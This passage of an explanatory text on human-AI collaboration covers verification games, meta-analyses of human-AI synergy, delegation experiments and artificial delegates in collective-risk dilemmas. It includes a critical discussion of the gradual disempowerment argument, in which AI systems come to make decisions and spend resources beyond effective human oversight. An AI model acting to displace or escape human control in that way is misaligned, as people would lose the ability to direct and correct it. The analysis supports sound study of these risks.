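Such an agent depends on citizens who make the effort to correct it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models what happens when many people have to decide how much effort to make.

Hila describes five ways of using AI. People can argue with its output and accept only what they can justify themselves. They can develop a result with it over several rounds, or audit what it produces before they use it. They can reserve careful checking for tasks where an error would have serious consequences. Or they can accept whatever it produces unless an error is obvious. Users move between these approaches depending on how far they have learned to trust the system, how many errors they notice and how tiresome they find the checking. Those who mainly want a lot of output will probably end up accepting nearly everything, partly because fluent text hides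 the errors that would have made them more careful.

The person who checks shared knowledge does the work, while everyone who relies on it benefits. Suppose two engineers from different towns add well readings to a common database, and an AI system drafts their entries. When either engineer checks their own entries, the better data is worth 3 to each of them, but the engineer who checks spends effort worth 4.

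| | He checks | He does not check |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | Each gets 2 | She gets −1, he gets 3 |
| She does not check | She gets 3, he gets −1 | Each gets 0 |

As with the towns' cutbacks, each person gets 1 more by skipping the check than by doing it, whatever the other does. So both skip it and get 0, when they could have had 2 each by checking. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Hila writes the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for skipping while the other person checks (3 here), R is what each gets if both check (2), P is what each gets if neither does (0), and S is the payoff for checking alone (−1).

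A meter on the river could show who was still pumping. But an unchecked entry looks the same as a checked one, so the engineers may not notice that their cooperation has broken down until the bad data causes problems.

By then they may find it hard to go back. In Hila's equation, the benefit of delegating is

U = P(n)/C + rn

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort, and r is the gain from each additional person who works the same way. Quality eventually falls as n grows, because errors spread and people get worse at spotting them. Researchers have begun to measure this loss of skill.

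Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person's gain is the quality of their work divided by the effort it takes, plus twice the share of people who work the same way. Careful work takes an effort of 4 and always has a quality of 10. Delegating takes an effort of 2, but its quality falls steadily from 10 to 4 as everybody takes it up. While everybody is careful, each person gets 10/4 + 2 = 4.5. The first person to delegate gets about 10/2 = 5. Once everybody delegates, each gets 4/2 + 2 = 4, which is less than they started with, but anyone who returns to careful work alone gets only 10/4 = 2.5.

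Whether talking helps depends on the payoffs. Hila thinks that small teams often face a coordination problem, in which everybody wants the same thing but nobody wants to go first. Suppose two partners get 4 each if both disclose how they used AI and where their information came from, and 2 each if neither does. If only one discloses, that partner gets 1 and the other gets 3. Neither partner gains by breaking an agreement to disclose, so a frank conversation may be enough. The two engineers, however, would still gain by breaking their agreement. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Hila argues that people who openly discuss a norm take on an obligation to keep it, which would make cheating less attractive. Seeing colleagues get more done with AI can make cheating more attractive, because it shows people what they lose by holding back.

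Institutions can change the payoffs directly. If an auditor examines one in ten of the engineers' entries and fines them for each one they didn't check, a fine above 10 outweighs, on average, the gain of 1 from skipping a check. The auditor must be able to tell whether anyone checked, so records of sources matter as much as the fine. Hila also describes a mixed outcome, in which a persistent minority of careful users keeps the whole population from shifting to delegation.

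In this model, Hila assumes the order of the payoffs and has no data on how often real workplaces match that order. An accountant who signs the result and may lose her licence over an error already has good reason to check. The model fits best where many people contribute to something they share and nobody can trace an error to its source.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues consider what would happen if people across society handed AI most of the work as well as the checking. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its future, even if no machine seized power and each AI system followed its instructions.

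The argument begins with why institutions serve people. People influence them openly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but institutions also need people, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and any of them may refuse to cooperate. If the keeper of the river's main gate lives in the lower town, the other towns will hesitate to cut off its water, even if the councils have voted to do so. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as governments that need their citizens less. These states live on oil or similar income and can be less answerable to the public.

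This evidence is suggestive but mixed. Norway struck oil in 1969 and stayed a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. Politicians in many countries court pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. So people clearly have sources of influence besides their work. But pensioners live in countries that other people's work keeps running, and a government that wanted to cancel their votes would need human police to cooperate. No state has ever been able to do without people altogether, which makes this premise hard to test.

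The next premise is that AI could remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may come to compete with people in nearly all mental work, and that companies that insist on close human oversight would then lose out to those that don't. The expectation of being replaced could itself speed this up, because few people will spend ten years training for a job a machine may soon do.

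By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but took decades to do it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and working with AI and controlling it to become a growing part of people's jobs.

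In his lecture, Narayanan supported this view with the history of factories. Owners who only replaced their steam engines with electric ones were disappointed, and it took 40 years to work out how to rearrange factories around electric power. He also reported that leading models' accuracy on two benchmarks had risen steeply over about two years, but their reliability by only five or ten percentage points. Even in software, where AI has advanced quickly, he estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work to begin with. People still have to decide what to build and answer for what they release. He compared the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who leaves the heavy lifting to the machine but stays in control.

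Critics have attacked the comparison with earlier technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can rely on controlling AI systems without aligning them (giving them aims that suit people). Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) describes AI as "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. *AI is not normal technology* attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to readers who would like it to be true. That may be right, but it has no bearing on how fast AI will spread. The essay's thesis also does not depend on models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had drawn people to their essay. Narayanan makes an exception for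 a future break in the trend, such as one caused by self-improving AI systems.

For gradual disempowerment, though, speed may matter less than this debate suggests. A change that takes forty years can still be complete, and people may be slower to notice it. How much work machines eventually leave to people matters more. Institutions will keep needing people as long as people decide what to build and answer for the results. If machines take over those jobs too, slow adoption only postpones the problem. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of similar accounts, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people still did a fifth of the essential jobs, those people could still go on strike.

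The natural legal reply to the argument is that people would keep their votes and property even if they lost their jobs. Shareholders don't have to work for a company to replace its board, and voters could tax automated firms and pay everyone an income. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who assume that advanced AI will dissolve human institutions. They quote an optimist, the investor Marc Andreessen, but a pessimist can make the same mistake.

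Kulveit and colleagues expect that humans could keep legal control but have little real influence. Politicians would still pass the laws, but they would ask AI systems what to propose, how to word it and what the existing law is. They would be like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, who has formal authority over decisions that somebody else really makes. Property also protects only those who have it. If a few thousand people owned nearly all the machines, humanity would still be in charge, but most humans would have little economic leverage. They would depend on their votes, but their government could manage without their taxes and use machines to stop their protests. The legal reply is therefore more convincing if voters act while employers and governments still need them, though a later government could repeal the resulting laws.

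The last premise is that losses in one part of society cause losses in others. Companies can spend profits from automation on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did with its profits for decades. Fixing one loss can also cause another. If a state taxes AI profits to give everyone an income, households can pay their bills, but they now rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

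Culture may also lose a safeguard. Harmful ideas used to die out with the communities they ruined, but machines could go on spreading them. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts became training data, and models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

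Kulveit and colleagues describe these links between institutions as indifferent to human values. If so, corrections can spread through them as well as harm, and many states did eventually restrict tobacco advertising and smoking in public places. To show that harm will usually prevail, the argument also needs the claim that whoever holds back will lose to whoever doesn't. Within a country, the law can stop a company from gaining an advantage by dismissing its human overseers, much as it can stop one from saving money by dumping waste. Rival states have no comparable authority above them, so the argument is hardest to dismiss for armies and for industries that governments consider vital to their power.

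The argument also has a weaker and a stronger version. In "relative" disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or even food, because machines can use the same resources more profitably. The relative version needs fewer assumptions and seems considerably more likely. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much those systems spend without supervision. These figures could show whether disempowerment is under way but wouldn't stop it, and they warn that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

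### Partnership as a goal

Some people want to design institutions that keep people involved, without waiting to find out whether machines could replace them. *Plurality* (2024), a book by the economist Glen Weyl, Taiwan's first digital minister Audrey Tang and a large group of collaborators, argues for technology that helps people cooperate across social differences. The book contrasts this with a future in which AI planners run society and one in which individuals deal with each other mainly through markets. It treats disagreement as a source of knowledge and new ideas, which would be wasted if a single machine decided for everybody.

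Taiwan's 2015 debate on how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber is a well-known example. Participants wrote short statements in a program called Polis and voted on each other's, but they couldn't reply to one another. The program grouped people who voted alike and picked out statements that had support in every group. In the river case, it might show that farmers and fishers both want meters that everyone can read. Officials and citizens would still have to decide what to do about that and about any remaining disagreements. The approach also depends on people taking part, so it is limited by the shortage of attention that worried Hidalgo.

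In a 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way for people to direct AI decision-making without considering every question themselves. Competing programs answer a large number of questions, and a human jury carefully answers a small sample of them. The programs whose answers best match the jury's get the most influence over the result.

If the towns have 10,000 questions about which of two repairs matters more, a jury of residents might answer 200 of them. That is enough to tell a program that agrees with the jury 90 per cent of the time from one that agrees 75 per cent of the time, but too few to catch rare disasters reliably. If a program makes a terrible choice once in every thousand answers, the jury's sample has an 82 per cent chance of missing all of them. The programs' makers also have to submit the answers before anyone knows which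 questions the jury will get, or they could take care over only those. The jury has no influence over questions that nobody thought to ask.

Sampling fits Buterin's view of how people behave. According to HODL FM, a cryptocurrency news site, he thinks the old ideal of verifying everything has failed in practice because people were never going to do it. He wants to make it workable with language models that run on people's own computers and software that checks cryptographic proofs for them. MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* reported his frustration with developers who make AI as autonomous as possible, when he thinks more openings for human input would improve results and safety. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss "sanctuary technology", which would help people coordinate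 and keep them safe without taking away their freedom.

### Steering without understanding

People who no longer understand a machine's work can direct it only if they can see where it is taking them, notice quickly when it goes wrong, and stop it. Drivers can do all three with a car, which is why most of them get where they want to go even though they couldn't repair the engine.

The towns might be able to steer the program when it comes to their order of priority. If the councils put fish first and the fish die anyway, the lower town will know by autumn without reading the program's code, and it can demand a change in spring. Steering is much harder when the result takes twenty years to appear, as with a slowly falling water table, because by then the towns may have no other way to run their pumps. It is also harder when a result has many possible causes and the program's explanation is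 the only one available. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people may need more AI to review what AI systems decide. A second program from a different maker could help, but not much if it learned from the same data.

People also discover what they want partly by working on the problem themselves. A councillor who spends a week with the lower town's accounts may learn that losing the fishery would close the school. If she only picks between "minimise economic loss" and "protect livelihoods" on a screen, she may not realise that her choice could close the school.

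Even the crane operator in Narayanan's comparison has to understand the machine as well as operate it. It is unclear how much people would still do in the future he expects. One participant in the online forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* thought he was imagining AI that could eventually run a whole company without human input. The owners of such a company could still set its aims and judge it by its annual results, if someone they trusted could check the accounts without relying on the AI.

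## Experiments on one person working with one AI system

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which one person does a task with one AI system, such as spotting fake reviews, reading medical scans or planning a trip. These experiments can test for two effects that are easy to confuse. Augmentation means that a person does better with the AI than without it. Synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone. Suppose a hospital's doctors read 70 per cent of scans correctly on their own, its program reads 90 per cent correctly, and the doctors reach 80 per cent when they use the program. This is augmentation because the doctors have improved, but it is not synergy because patients would get more accurate readings from the program alone.

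### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. The 106 experiments in those papers yielded 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several conditions or measured success in several ways.

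Some of the experiments counted correct answers and others rated quality, so the results needed a common scale. The one they used, Hedges' g, divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

g = (M₁ − M₂)/s × (1 − 3/(4N − 9))

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, and N is the total number of participants. The last factor corrects for small experiments' tendency to overstate the gap. It lowers g by about 4 per cent with 20 participants and hardly matters with several hundred. If hydrologists working alone average 70 correct forecasts out of 100, a large group using a program averages 76.4, and s is 10, then g is 0.64. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

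| Person and AI together, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
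| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, these experiments showed augmentation but not synergy. People did better with the AI than alone, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. The loss came from cases where the AI was better than the person.

In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced open-ended work such as text or images. The gain for creation tasks was not statistically significant, as it rested on only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval included zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines coming up with ideas, which people may do better, with routine filling-in, which a machine can take over. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and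 the person then chose between the two answers.

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong shows how much the person's own ability matters. It used two tasks with the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time at both. When telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds in photographs, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

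Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Some of the difference is arithmetic. By the overruling condition, if errors were independent, people judging reviews had to be 2.2 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to beat the AI, while people judging birds needed a ratio of only 0.63. But people do also seem to have judged well on the birds, because to reach 90 per cent they must have corrected the AI in more than three-quarters of the cases where it was wrong and they knew better.

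Most of the experiments behind these averages predate the widespread use of language models. The loss may have begun to fade within the period covered. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems tested, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate subtasks in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a sizeable loss or a very large gain. The meta-analysis therefore provides good evidence about people taking advice from AI, but too little to judge whether dividing the work helps.

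Even for advice, an average is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular hospital or water company. Vaccaro and colleagues attributed nearly 98 per cent of the variation in the synergy results to something other than sampling error, and they could explain only some of it. Their comparison is also demanding, because it sets the person and AI together against whichever of them did better alone. The experimenters learned which that was afterwards, but an organisation has to know in advance before it can rely on the better one alone. Most experiments also scored overall accuracy, which treats all errors alike. A radiologist who slightly lowers a program's accuracy may still be worth having if she catches the few mistakes that would kill a patient.

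The figure for augmentation may be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over the person alone, a pattern that often appears when researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias in the results on synergy.

### Finding out who was right

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that having the AI explain its answers or state its confidence made no significant difference. This is surprising, because an explanation should help people see when an answer is wrong. In their reanalysis of the same 74 papers, Berger and colleagues suggest that this is because participants seldom found out whether the AI had been right, so they had no way of learning which explanations to believe.

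The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice or feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed during the experiment. The rest averaged over all tasks, so a participant who misjudged the AI at first but learned to judge it better by the end would appear mediocre throughout.

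Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Berger and colleagues estimated an 84 per cent probability that feedback was associated with higher synergy. When the AI gave explanations, synergy was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations.

The negative figure is the more certain of the two. It comes from 148 effect sizes, and its 95 per cent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given the model and the data) runs from −0.48 to −0.11. The positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and research teams that chose to give feedback may also have chosen easier tasks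 or better explanations. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time allowing for one other characteristic of the studies, and the effects kept the same direction. That is somewhat reassuring, but they say that only new experiments can establish the cause.

If feedback does matter, many experiments have underestimated what people can do at work, where they may use the same system for years. Feedback would also help more in some jobs than in others. The hydrologist learns within a week whether her station had enough water, but an official who refuses somebody a loan on a program's advice never finds out whether that person would have repaid it.

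### Who hands the case to whom

A person and an AI can also divide cases between them, so that only one of them decides each case. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, compared letting the person assign the cases with letting the AI assign them. In August 2018 the researchers had 449 people, recruited online, choose one of ten labels for each of 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. An image-recognition program labelled 77 of the photographs correctly. People working alone averaged 72 per cent. People who could pass any photograph to the program, without seeing its answer, averaged 74 per cent, which was not significantly better than people working alone and was worse than the program alone.

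In the reverse arrangement, the program passed some of the photographs to the person. It scores each possible answer by how likely it is to be right, and the person's answer counted whenever the program's best score fell below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. These pairs averaged 87 per cent accuracy. Only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the program alone, so even people who were poor at the task were useful. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have reached about 90 per cent if every photograph had gone to whichever of the two would get it right.

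The delegation in this arrangement was simulated. Participants labelled all 100 photographs, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers the program would have asked for. People given only the hard photographs might concentrate more, or get fed up sooner.

Delegating well depends mostly on knowing when you are likely to be wrong. The program's scores were a good guide to its likely errors, but people judged their own ability well only on easy photographs. Among the photographs that fewer than 70 per cent of people could label correctly, participants were no more likely to delegate the hardest than the least hard. Fügener and colleagues say participants lacked metaknowledge, the ability to assess what one knows.

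Participants might also have lacked a good rule for delegating, or disliked relying on a machine. To test this, the researchers asked another 453 people to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. They let one group delegate freely, advised a second to delegate every photograph it rated below 4, and delegated those photographs automatically for a third. The advised group delegated 34 per cent of its photographs, compared with 13 per cent in the group that delegated freely, so people were willing enough to use the program. But accuracy rose only from 75 per cent to 77 with the advice and 78 with the automatic rule, about what the program achieved by itself. People who delegated freely were still wrong about 13 per cent of the photographs they kept and rated 4.

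In a later experiment with 289 people, half saw their own answer, the program's answer and the correct one after every photograph. This feedback made no difference to how much they delegated or how accurate they were. Feedback might still help when it comes with explanations. These participants got none, and Berger and colleagues also found no benefit from feedback without them. Accuracy in both groups was also about 20 percentage points lower than in the earlier experiments, which Fügener and colleagues link to the quality of online work during the pandemic. Participants may have put in too little effort to learn much from the feedback.

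The program still delegated well when its own accuracy fell. With blurred photographs, it was right 54 per cent of the time and people were right 48 per cent, but the rule with the best threshold would have brought the pair to about 63. The researchers found that threshold by trying every possible one on the results, which slightly overstates the pair's accuracy, but nearly every other threshold would also have made the pair more accurate than either partner alone.

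Newer models don't guarantee such a gain. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares rules for routing each item either to a person or to one of two AI models, Gemini and Sonnet. On one set of 717 items, Sonnet alone was right 53.4 per cent of the time and unaided people 46.1 per cent. Perfect routing between them would have been right 70.4 per cent of the time, because people correctly answered many items that Sonnet got wrong. But the routing rules couldn't identify whether the person or the model was right, and none did better than the model it used.

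People also lose some control when the AI decides which cases to delegate, as Fügener and colleagues acknowledge. They see only the cases the AI sends them, so they have less oversight than someone who reviews every case, even badly.

### Language models and agents

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who wrote the 2024 meta-analysis, have since built a version that updates itself. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes AI agents that search for new experiments on generative AI, screen them and extract the results. By late October 2026 the new version covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The pattern found in 2024 therefore also holds on average for generative AI.

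The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, against 451 for augmentation, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20. The agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. A model from another company matched 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include, and the mismatches were mainly papers whose full text it couldn't get. *AutoAnalysis* also includes only peer-reviewed work, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments must have used models that their makers have since replaced.

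In 2024, dividing the work between people and AI made no significant difference, but in the newer experiments, those who handled different subtasks showed more augmentation and more synergy. This fits the idea that advice is a poor way to combine two decision-makers. However, the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and a team that divides the work carefully may also be careful in other ways. The researchers treat the result as something for future experiments to check.

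Even the effect of augmentation varies greatly from one setting to another. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without it. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85 per cent of the students with the model made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did.

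Improving patients' health is harder than improving diagnosis. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers saw 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the model and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were somewhat lower with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. When so few treatments fail, a trial can easily miss a modest benefit. The clinicians were also qualified and saw mostly ordinary cases, so the model had less to add than it did for students facing a disease they had barely heard of.

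AI may slow experts down. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial in which 16 experienced programmers, working on software they knew very well, took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. Coding tools have improved a great deal since, so the figure is out of date, but the trial still shows that people don't automatically benefit from a tool, even when they are free to ignore it.

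Unlike these three trials, an experiment on managing stock provides evidence about synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants in a classroom decide how much of a product to order in each period. Ordering too little loses sales, and excess stock costs money to store. A standard formula calculates a recommended order from past demand, the expected delivery time and these costs. A language model can adjust that recommendation for things the formula ignores, such as higher demand for swimwear in summer. Each participant played three games, one under each of the arrangements that involve a person. Scores are profits on a common scale.

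| Who decides on the order | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, using the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, using the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, advised by the language model and the formula | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from the person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who took the model's advice and made the final decision did better than the model alone and better than people with only the formula, a synergy that this arrangement usually fails to produce. The model was slightly stronger than the people here, so a loss would have fit the older pattern, though the gap is hardly large enough to make either the better partner. Baek and colleagues found that people stepped in at the right moments, for example when the model failed to account for a shipment that was never going to arrive. Players also saw the results of each order before placing the next,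 feedback that most earlier experiments lacked.

The average score could rise because weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it, even if nobody did better than both they and the model would have done alone. By comparing the spread of scores with and without the model's advice, Baek and colleagues calculated that at least 30 to 60 per cent of people, depending on the game, did beat both. But these results come from only three games, and the people playing without the model's advice had the formula to help them.

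In this task, the gain from collaboration disappeared under delegation, when the model placed the orders and people could only give it strategic guidance at set pauses. A person who steps in every fourth period may be too late to respond to a lost shipment.

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, put the AI in charge and got a better result. Language-model agents often call on software tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, and in this study the agent called on the person in the same way. It broke the task into steps, did most of them itself, and turned to the person for an ability it lacked, such as creative judgment, for information that only the person had, or for permission. The day before, participants had filled in a questionnaire about what they could contribute and what they wanted to decide for themselves.

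The 32 participants planned trips or outlined stories with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each did one task with the AI in charge and a similar one in the usual way, leading the chat themselves. The travel plans were scored for accuracy against requirements such as the budget and valid flight numbers, and averaged 87 per cent when the AI led and 73 per cent when people led. Twenty human raters also tended to prefer the stories from the AI-led sessions. The writers reported less mental effort when the AI led, and one travel planner called the usual arrangement a "management burden".

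This experiment can't show synergy, because neither the people nor the AI did the tasks alone. It compares two ways of working together, and the AI-led version also came with step-by-step guidance and encouragement, which may account for some of the improvement. But it suggests why guidance from people was more useful here than in the stock game. The agent asked for specific information when a choice depended on it, whereas the stock players had to work out at fixed intervals what information might help the model. A travel plan also depends on the traveller's preferences, which a model can't infer from a flight timetable.

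Some participants said the strong guidance left them feeling "carried along". Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints where people can take back control. They argue that people in the AI-led version keep their agency because the agent asks them about the choices that matter. That is true only if the agent recognises which choices matter to each person. For example, a traveller who would rather take the train may never get to say so if the agent asks only which flight she prefers.

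## Experiments on artificial delegates in games of shared cost

Each person ordering stock or planning trips worked with one AI system, and nobody else's choices affected the result. When the three towns negotiate a cutback, each may send a program, and its result then depends partly on what the other towns' programs do. Researchers study such situations with games played for small sums of money, in which a group must share a cost and each member would rather the others paid it.

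### Twenty coins for certain

In a collective-risk dilemma, the members of a group must together pay enough to reach a target, or they risk losing whatever they kept. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 as a model of climate change. Countries pay now to cut emissions, and all of them face danger later if their combined effort is too small.

In one version, four players start with 40 coins each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays up to 4 coins into a common pool, and nobody gets these coins back. If the pool holds at least 80 coins at the end, the players keep what they have left. If it holds less, there is a 50 per cent risk that they all lose everything.

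If everyone pays 2 coins a round, the pool reaches exactly 80 and each player is certain to keep 20. If nobody pays, each player has an even chance of keeping 40 or losing everything, which is also worth 20 on average. Players who care only about their average winnings therefore have no reason to prefer paying. But if the risk of losing everything is 90 per cent, paying nothing is worth only 4 coins on average, while paying still leaves 20.

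| What the group does | Average kept at 10% risk | At 50% risk | At 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays 2 a round (pool of 80) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Nobody pays | 36 | 20 | 4 |
| The group just misses (pool of 78) | about 18 | about 10 | about 2 |

A near miss is the worst of the three outcomes at every level of risk, because the players bear almost the whole cost and still face the gamble.

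In the towns' cutback, a town gained by not cutting, whatever the others did. Here a player can gain by contributing. If the other three players pay 60 coins between them and the risk is 90 per cent, the fourth keeps 20 by paying the missing 20, but only 4 on average by refusing. If the others pay nothing, she can't reach the target alone, and every coin she pays is wasted. So at a 90 per cent risk, the group's main problem is coordination. A group that fails at a 50 per cent risk may have chosen to gamble. Even when everyone wants to reach the target, they may disagree about the shares, because at a 90 per cent risk a player could pay as much as 36 coins to save the group and do no worse on average than if she had paid nothing and let it fail.

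Real climate policy is messier, because nobody knows the exact target and countries differ in wealth and in how much they stand to lose.

### Choosing a delegate before the game

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which groups of six played for a shared target of 120. Each player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round, and a group that missed the target faced a 90 per cent risk of loss. Most participants were students in Brussels.

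| Who played | People | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | 72 | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six agents that people picked from a set of five | 90 | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents that people programmed | 48 | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 48 | 16 | 68.8% |

Three of the five ready-made agents each paid a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4). A "compensator" paid only if the other five players had put in 10 or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" agent paid only if they had put in 10 or more. Participants saw letters instead of these names. Those who programmed an agent chose its opening payment, a threshold, and what it would pay when the others' total was above, at or below that threshold.

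Few people used their agents to free-ride. Only 8.3 per cent of those who programmed an agent made one that never paid. People choosing among ready-made agents picked the most generous one more often than a model based on human play had predicted, and picked the one that never paid less often. This is a little surprising, because earlier research found that people who delegate to another person tend to choose someone selfish.

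Fernández Domingos and colleagues think delegation helped because it committed people to a plan. When people played for themselves, they usually opened with 2 coins but paid that amount less and less often as the game went on. In groups that failed, zero payments became more common around the middle of the game. A player who sees two others pay nothing may stop paying too, out of anger or fear of being exploited. An agent keeps to its program, so its owner can't hold back or retaliate on impulse.

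It may not matter that the delegate is a machine. In an earlier experiment by Celso de Melo and colleagues, people acted more fairly through programmed agents than in person, but the effect was the same when they simply stated in advance what they would do in each situation.

The experiment was too small to show convincingly that delegation raises the success rate. Twenty of the 23 groups that delegated reached the target, compared with eight of the 12 that played for themselves. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this unusual would appear about one time in five if delegation made no difference. The groups that played for themselves also came from an earlier experiment.

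The mixed groups did no better than people alone, even though their agents came from programmed groups that had succeeded. The human players didn't know which members were agents. In the mixed groups that failed, 80 per cent of the people believed that the humans had paid more, when the agents had paid very slightly more. This is weak evidence, because those groups included only 15 people, but it suggests that people may readily blame a machine for a shared failure.

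Most people who had used an agent said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had programmed one were more willing to delegate again. Those who preferred to play for themselves may have wanted to be able to change their minds during the game, which committing to an agent prevented.

### Right on average and wrong in half the groups

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that found a serious drawback to this commitment. The researchers recruited 460 people online to play the four-player game at a 50 per cent risk. Of the 115 groups, 71 used agents programmed by their members and 44 played for themselves. Some groups could pay only 0, 2 or 4 in a round, while others could pay any whole number from 0 to 4. After the game,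 participants learned that they would play again with the same group, and those with agents could reprogram them.

With three choices, delegating groups paid significantly more than groups that played for themselves, but they didn't reach the target significantly more often. With five choices, the amounts paid didn't differ significantly, but the groups playing for themselves reached the target much more often. In both games, 91 per cent of them did, compared with around half of the delegating groups.

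Groups can pay the right amount on average and still often fail. Suppose the target is 80 coins, and one group pays 70 while another pays 90. Their average is 80, but the first group misses the target, and its members keep about 11 coins each on average. The second group pays more than it needs to, and its members keep 17.5 each. If both groups had paid 80, everyone would have kept 20. Terrucha and colleagues describe this problem as a lack of precision. The delegating groups' totals were widely scattered around the target, while people playing for themselves usually landed close to it.

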